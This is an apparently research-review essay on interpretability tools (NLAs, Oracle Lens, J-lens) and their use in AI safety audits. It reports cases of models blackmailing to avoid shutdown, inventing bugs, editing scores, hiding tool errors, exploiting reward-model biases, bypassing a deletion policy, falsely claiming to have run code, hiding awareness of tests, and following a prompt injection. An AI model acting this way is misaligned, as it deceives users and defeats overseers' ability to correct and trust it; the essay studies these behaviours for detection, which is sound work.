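In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it was given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it was given the text itself, so the descriptions did more than copy the text. They might report something Qwen represents but does not normally output, as Bazzani and Mossing believe. But the verbalizer is itself a trained copy of Qwen, so it could also have recovered features of the text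 and become more likely to draw conclusions from them.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the false claims. For the last 50 training steps, they used another model to reward claims that the text supported and penalise those it contradicted. This substantially improved accuracy, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Even 50 steps made the NLA less sensitive to injected concepts, perhaps because the reward makes the verbalizer less likely to mention anything absent from the text.

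Editing the descriptions offers a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description from the carrot poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the model's activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The vector might only have promoted the word "mouse", so a second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but it learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the reward's effect on the model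 was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld interpret these results more cautiously. The difference vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn sentences into effective vectors, which could be true even if the original description was wrong. Making the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation would help test this. If the resulting vector worked just as well, the experiment would provide little evidence about the accuracy of the original description.

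### How Oracle Lens works

The Oracle Lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces alongside Template Lens, restricts the reconstructor much more tightly. Its output is a list of short phrases, each with its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 in four stages:

1. They train a reconstructor to map phrases from Claude's replies to Template Lens vectors. It can then produce a direction for a phrase that has no template.
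2. They use the reconstructor to build a large dictionary of phrase directions, and approximate sample activations as sums of a few entries. The phrases chosen for an activation become its label.
3. They train a second model, the oracle, to produce these phrases when it receives the activation.
4. They freeze the reconstructor and improve the oracle with reinforcement learning. The oracle proposes phrases, and its reward depends on how much of the activation their directions can explain.

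To read a new activation h, the oracle writes K phrases p₁ to p_K, and the frozen reconstructor r turns each into a direction. A least-squares fit then finds the weights that minimise

‖h − Σ_i a_i r(p_i)‖², with every a_i ≥ 0

Requiring non-negative weights keeps the list interpretable. Suppose h = (1, 0) and the oracle proposes two phrases with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). With weights of 1.25 and −0.75, the sum reproduces h exactly, but only by subtracting the second phrase. A reader would see that phrase on the list although the activation contains none of it. With non-negative weights, the first phrase gets a weight of 0.8 and the second gets 0, and the fit explains 64% of the squared length of h. The reconstruction is worse, but the only phrase it uses has a direction that points partly along h.

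After training, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance of whitened activations from Claude's turns in new conversations. This is not directly comparable with the 60% to 80% for NLAs, because after whitening a method cannot score well by recovering only the few directions in which activations vary most. Gurnee and colleagues accept that Oracle Lens reconstructs less. They suggest that it may extract only what is in the workspace, while an NLA tries to reproduce the whole activation.

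### What Oracle Lens finds

The lens produced ten four-token phrases for a Python function that deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. They included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", before the model had commented on the code. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of acetaminophen, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic". In the email scenario, where the J-lens showed only "black" and "ext", they included "blackmail him by revealing". These phrases preserve some of the relations that a token list loses, such as those between the keys and the loop and between the blackmail and its method.

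The error message also shows how hard such phrases are to check. Python reports this mistake as a RuntimeError, not a TypeError. The model may have predicted the wrong error, the oracle may have described the activation incorrectly, or the directions for the two phrases may be too similar for the fit to distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues also selected the examples they published, and for two of the nine prompts they show the best-fitting of five attempts.

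At most positions, the phrases resembled a continuation of the text, but at line breaks, full stops and similar positions, they often commented on the situation. For example, at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When Gurnee and colleagues let Haiku continue from the same position, it wrote only ordinary next words such as "2 hours ago", so the oracle was doing more than predicting the next words. That alone does not show that Haiku had formed the thought, because the oracle could have recovered the gist of the email and added a comment that Claude models tend to make.

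Gurnee and colleagues suspect that Oracle Lens produces fewer false descriptions than an NLA. An NLA trains its verbalizer and reconstructor together, so the reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbalizer tends to write, including falsehoods. Oracle Lens removes this source of error by freezing the reconstructor, but they have not measured the difference. A false phrase still earns a reward if its direction lies near the activation, and the reconstructor was trained on templates that do not reliably distinguish words with similar meanings.

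Others have since built similar lenses for Qwen3.6-27B, with weaker results. *Oracle Lens* explains 15% to 19% of the whitened variance with eight phrases, compared with 48% for the phrases used as training labels. Doubling the labels from 100,000 to 200,000 did not help. For a later version, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning against a frozen reconstructor raised the figure from 12.0% to 15.5%. Most of the gap to the labels thus seems to come from the oracle's difficulty in finding suitable phrases, not from a lack of them. An NLA for the same model, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reached an FVE of about 78%, though on a different layer and by the more lenient measure.

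### Comparison with Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues compared a public version of Oracle Lens with Concept Lens on Qwen3.6-27B. Both read the same activation at layer 44 for each of the 2,400 clozes and could return up to ten phrases. The table shows how often the missing concept appeared.

| Method | Concept appears within a phrase (%) | A phrase matches the concept exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 1.08 | 1.08 |
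| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Oracle Lens | 2.17 | 0.38 |

All the rates are very low. The public version could read layer 44, which is just before the layers where this model's concepts become readable, roughly 50 to 60. The first column is the fairer comparison, because Oracle Lens writes descriptive phrases rather than bare names. In that column, the R-lens version found about 67 concepts, Oracle Lens 52 and the J-lens version 26, which is too few to establish a ranking. Concept Lens also uses the original sentence when it searches for candidates, while Oracle Lens receives only the activation. Oracle Lens therefore did about as well with less information, but a test on a layer where both methods work would be more informative.

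The difference in computing time is much clearer. From trial runs, Gong and colleagues estimate that training an Oracle Lens for one layer of this model takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 processor, compared with at most 0.1 hours to calibrate Concept Lens for 52 layers. Once trained, Oracle Lens takes 5.1 seconds to read one layer, slightly longer than Concept Lens takes to read all 52.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so they consider it impractical to describe the activation at every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

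### A test on silent bugs

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (August 2026) comes closest to separating what a model has worked out from what a describer might add. Qwen3.6-27B reads a short program that contains a bug, with no question attached, and a version of Oracle Lens writes ten descriptions of the activation at the end of the file. The test uses only bugs that Qwen rarely or never mentions when it continues the file. Qwen must also predict the faulty output when asked what the program prints, and explain the bug when asked what is wrong. Each program has a corrected version, so a describer that guesses from the topic alone should report problems in both.

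One program subtracts three orders of 4 from a stock of 10 and prints −2. Nine of the lens's ten descriptions gave a negative result, one of them exactly "Expected: -2", although the code contains no minus sign for a negative number. For a corrected version of the program, the descriptions gave positive numbers. Across 24 corrected programs, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%. Random vectors produced mostly gibberish, and activations from other programs produced empty or irrelevant descriptions. These controls are good evidence that the description depends on the activation, and that the activation contained more than the program's general topic.

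In this case, however, the free text added little to a token list. The logit lens had "Negative" among its top ten tokens at the same position. The Oracle Lens gave a specific number, but it was usually wrong. On a program that should print −53.52, six of ten descriptions gave negative totals, such as −5 and −34, which had the right sign but the wrong value.

Other bugs did not appear in the lens's output. For a program that prints a battery level of 104%, the lens produced phrases about batteries at 10% and 100%. For one that charges the wrong customers for delivery, it mentioned only shipping costs. No description of any program explained why the bug occurred. These omissions don't prove that the lens failed. The evaluation treats them as proof because Qwen can work out the faulty output and explain the bug on request. But Qwen may calculate 104 only when asked what the program prints,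 just as Sonnet 4.5 represented the name of a text's dialect mainly when asked for it. The number could also be in an activation at another layer or position. If a simple probe could recover 104 from the activation the lens was given, the lens would clearly be at fault.

### Whether text can convey content that has no word

Free text can in principle express much of what a token list cannot. "About 46 characters into the line" is an ordinary English phrase, but no single token stands for it. However, training may not reward a verbalizer for including such a detail. If the character count accounts for 1% of the variance of an NLA's activations, a description that omits it loses at most 0.01 in FVE, and the verbalizer can easily gain more by quoting a few words from the text.

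Bazzani and Mossing observed something like this with mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method increasingly often early in training, then less often as training continued, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced details useful to an investigator. Oracle Lens is further restricted because it builds its directions from contexts in which a model is about to write a phrase. It may therefore have no direction for a count that the model uses to place a line break without writing it.

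When a describer has no suitable phrase, it may produce a close but inexact one. The battery levels of 100% and the negative totals with the wrong value could both be examples. Similarly, a description such as "close to the end of a long line" would be true and might help the reconstructor, but it would replace a precise count with a rough category. A reader who saw only the description could not tell how precise the model's representation was.

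Researchers could find out by changing the content in small steps. They already know the curve along which activations for character counts lie, so they could move an activation from the point for 40 to the point for 52 without changing the text. If the description changed from 40 to 52 characters, it would reflect the count itself. If it stayed the same, or changed only between "middle" and "end of the line", it would convey at most a category. Describing the difference between the two activations, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences* does with other pairs, might make the count easier to detect because most of the unrelated content would cancel out.

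The reconstruction can also be used to check whether the description keeps the property. Let u be a direction along which the activation changes with the property, and ĥ the activation rebuilt from the text. Researchers could compare u · ĥ with u · h over many examples. Even an NLA with an FVE of 0.8 might show no relation between the two, which would mean the description has lost the property. If they agree closely, researchers could then put ĥ back into the model and see whether the line still breaks in the right place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this kind of replacement with the edited rabbit poem. It had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

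Even a successful replacement would not show which words in the description conveyed the count. If changing only the number moved the line break to match, that would show that the number conveyed it.

Some content may be impossible to describe in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which other methods can detect but the model may be unable to express. They do not know whether an NLA would find it. They also note that an NLA describes what one activation contains, not how activations relate to one another. It could report the correct count at every position in a line without showing that the counts form a curve.

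## What the limit means for safety audits

Safety auditors look inside a model because it can reach a conclusion without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 before Anthropic released it in July 2026, and in one evaluation the model mentioned in only 9.8% of runs that it might be in a test. But when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic imitations, it was right 95% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes the institute's warning that models may be able to act on recognizing a test without saying that they recognize it. A token readout is an easy way to look for unstated reasoning. The auditor runs the lens over a transcript and reads the top tokens around the points where the model makes a decision.

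### Words that appeared in audits

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to several audits of Claude models. In the email scenario, where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the J-lens entries include "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair. At the text about the company's plan to shut the model down, they include "threat", "survival", "self" and "preservation". These entries are easy to follow because one common word can name most steps in the story, although the reader has to join "self" and "preservation".

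Other examples come from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in kernel code and decided to invent one. The readout included "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the readout included "manipulation" and "realistic".

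A third case shows how a suggestive word can mislead. Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't tell the user. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool returned the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret", which appeared right after the wrong output, is better evidence that the model was concealing something.

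"Fake" refers to something different in almost every audit. In the email scenario it refers to the situation, in the forged search results to someone else's text, and in the kernel case to a bug the model is about to invent. The token doesn't show who is faking what, so an auditor has to use the transcript to determine whether the model is detecting a deception or committing one.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as animal welfare and cheap food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it liked less. The token "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after the forced choice, though the model went on to argue for the less-liked option in 88% of cases. The token suggests that the model had an objection but doesn't identify it.

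### Removing the recognition of a test

In the email scenario, Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether recognising the test affected what Sonnet 4.5 did. No single token covers that recognition, so they used the 28 tokens they had picked by hand from the readouts for six versions of the scenario. Nine of these are word fragments, including "fict", "simul", "evalu" and "experi".

They then removed all 28 token vectors from the workspace layers at every position and ran each version 30 times. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%. In most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

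*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises an alternative explanation. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that never writes that it is in a test may reason differently from then on. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have included it. The chance of seeing none would be about 2%, though the true chance is probably higher because runs of the same prompt resemble one another. A cleaner control would stop the model from writing the 28 tokens without changing its activations. If the model still never attempted blackmail, the effect would have to come from what the vectors do inside it.

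The hand-made list adds another uncertainty. If part of the recognition has no token, the intervention left it in the activations, so the 7% may be too low. But the intervention may also have removed more than the recognition, because "fake" and "experiment" can stand for things unrelated to being tested.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering the unknown

An auditor who already suspects blackmail can search the readouts for "black", or build a direction for the whole word with Template Lens or Concept Lens, so the single-token limit is mostly an inconvenience. The limit is a bigger problem for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for and has to notice the concept in the list of tokens without searching for it.

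The best published example of discovery is the case of the forged search results, which alleged that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and instead told the user about made-up progress in interpretability. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of a prompt injection from a first reading, and that the tokens pointed to it. He suggests giving a language model the top ten tokens from every position and layer so that people don't have to read them all.

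Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a credit-card number validator, and counted words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the readout's top ten words at the start of the reply. These words were common in the cheating model's readouts and almost absent from a normal model's. They were already common earlier in training, when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating. Nanda is less impressed by this result because he suspects this kind of misalignment is easy to detect.

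The second model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes to get higher scores and hid this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there for a normal model, and the logit lens did not show them in the misaligned one.

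Nanda finds this very impressive because uncovering the hidden aim had taken many researchers a while. He cautions that such training may make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, which real misalignment might not do. Gurnee and colleagues also knew the aim when they chose which two words to count. The surrounding entries were mostly words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick out "reward" and "bias" and work out that they refer to flaws in reward models, even though "bias" could also mean prejudice. Comparing the model with a normal one and listing the tokens that appear in only one of the two would make this much easier, but a suitable normal model is not always available.

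Searching many lists also produces accidental matches. Suppose an auditor looks for 28 words in the top 20 at 1,000 positions and 20 layers, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the rankings were random, each word would appear about four times:

1,000 × 20 × 20 / 100,000 = 4

That makes 112 matches in total, but the actual number could be very different because real rankings are not random and neighbouring layers are similar. Even so, a few matches mean little unless the auditor knows how often the same words appear in harmless transcripts. Nanda wants more data on false positives for this reason, and considers the J-lens better at generating hypotheses than at validating them.

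Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as a useful addition to an audit, but one that can't clear a model by itself. They do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and they suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. They also list the lens's restriction to single tokens as a limitation. A plan whose key concept has no single-token name may therefore appear only as fragments or related words.

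This effect may show in a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, who gave an automated auditing agent access to different interpretability tools. By Nanda's account, the J-lens was moderately better than SAEs and matched NLAs in some settings. It was much worse when a model gamed its scoring (reward hacking) or unexpectedly switched languages. Nanda suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in single tokens because "reward" is so ambiguous. He also considers the agent's setup and the reference answers as possible causes. The reference answers depended on NLAs, which may have favoured the NLA.

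### What Qwen's Chinese tokens reveal

Qwen3.6-27B has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, so it gives an idea of what a lens might find with a richer vocabulary. Nanda's group uses the term "meta-tokens" for tokens that indicate what kind of processing a model is doing. The group's main examples are 什么意思 ("what does this mean"), two close variants, and 这句话 ("this sentence").

When a line of verse could have been prose, these phrases appear in the readout shortly before "poem" and "song". When the group put "A poem:" in front of such a line, the phrases mostly disappeared and words for genres replaced them. The phrases also appear on crossword clues and even a string of gibberish, so they may reflect general confusion rather than a decision to interpret the text.

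Pushing the activations away from the phrases' vectors makes Qwen miss puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay more often. Pushing them away from a random token's vector, also at the greatest strength that left the text coherent, has little or no effect. This makes it less likely that the intervention merely damaged the model.

Removing the phrases' vectors generally changed nothing, which the group attributes to token vectors being imprecise. If a token vector had a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses, removing it would eliminate only a quarter of the concept's squared length. Subtracting more of the token vector can cancel the rest.

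Another token, 大概率 ("most likely"), appears when a question has several reasonable answers. Asked where John went when he ran out of pencils, Qwen normally listed several kinds of shop. When the group pushed the activations away from this token, Qwen answered that he went to the stationery store. On five such questions, the unaltered model gave a single answer less than 12% of the time, and the intervention raised this rate significantly.

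The most informative case for auditors involves a token that does nothing when the group intervenes on it. When Qwen has to find the least common multiple (LCM) of two numbers, "gcd" appears in the readout, short for greatest common divisor. One way to find the LCM is

lcm(a, b) = a × b / gcd(a, b)

The token therefore suggests which method Qwen is using. Intervening on its token vector did not affect the answer, which would normally count against the idea. But the group also built a direction for each value of the divisor, by averaging activations over 20 prompts with that value and subtracting the average over all values. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the LCM is 270. After the group replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3, Qwen answered 810, exactly what the formula gives:

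27 × 90 / 3 = 810

Qwen therefore seems to use the divisor, although it may also use other methods. The word "gcd" led the researchers to the right hypothesis, but they needed a direction built without the lens to confirm it. An auditor who tested only the token vector would have wrongly dismissed the clue.

### A search for more of these tokens

The group then searched for other meta-tokens automatically, applying the J-lens to 500 to 1,000 samples from each of many datasets, including web text, mathematics problems, legal cases and coding conversations. They used a language model to propose candidate tokens and guess what computation each one indicated. They then filtered out tokens that were rare or predictable from the text, and people inspected the rest.

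The search found "gcd" and the hedging token, but only a handful of candidates survived. One was 追问 ("to press with further questions"), which appears when a user keeps following up. The researchers had hoped to find more, and they mainly blame the vocabulary, since the lens can reveal a kind of processing only if Qwen has a single token for it.

That is plausible, but the search had other limits. The group fitted their lens on only 25 passages, and they report that meta-tokens are more common in the readouts of the official J-lens for the same model. The search may therefore have missed some candidates because the lens was noisy. Repeating it with the existing phrase templates for Qwen3.6-27B would test the vocabulary explanation directly. If the new search found many more phrases with a real effect on the model, the single-token limit would have been the main obstacle.

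The filters would also need to change for an audit. Requiring a token to recur across many samples removes noise, but it would also remove a concept that appears in only one transcript, and that transcript may be the auditor's only evidence of a harmful plan.

### Free text in recent system cards

Anthropic's recent system cards rely on free text for this kind of evidence. An investigating model reads transcripts and NLA descriptions of the activations, and looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the audited model wrote or go beyond it. The sections on model internals in the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 report no token readouts. Both free-text descriptions and token readouts exist for the audit of Opus 4.6, where NLAs revealed unstated awareness of being tested, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*.

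While auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap, but it never did. The NLA's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another task, a policy blocked the model from deleting data, and the model used a workaround. Just before it did, the descriptions indicated that it believed the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not.

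Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which the model could not run code but reported that one strategy won "in my runs". The NLA's text at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". In a long emotional support conversation, the NLA described the exchange as "a reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a test, which gives that description some independent support.

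A token list would lose the important part of most of these findings. "User" and "approved" could appear together whether the model believed that it had approval, lacked it or needed it. "Ran" and "simulation" would look the same with or without "never". The free text needs checking too, because an NLA can describe things that are not in the activation. In the coding session, the NLA could have picked up from the transcript that the model had no tools and inferred that the results were invented. Anthropic took these examples mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, and from early versions of the models, so they don't show how common such reasoning is in the released versions. Applying the J-lens to the same activations would show how much of each finding a token list could have provided.

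The card for Mythos 5.2 quantifies unstated awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

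Gurnee and colleagues made such an estimate by removing the 28 token vectors, but only for one scenario and an older model. Auditors could repeat the experiment on newer models, removing directions for whole phrases, such as "this is only a test", and comparing the effect with that of removing single words and fragments.
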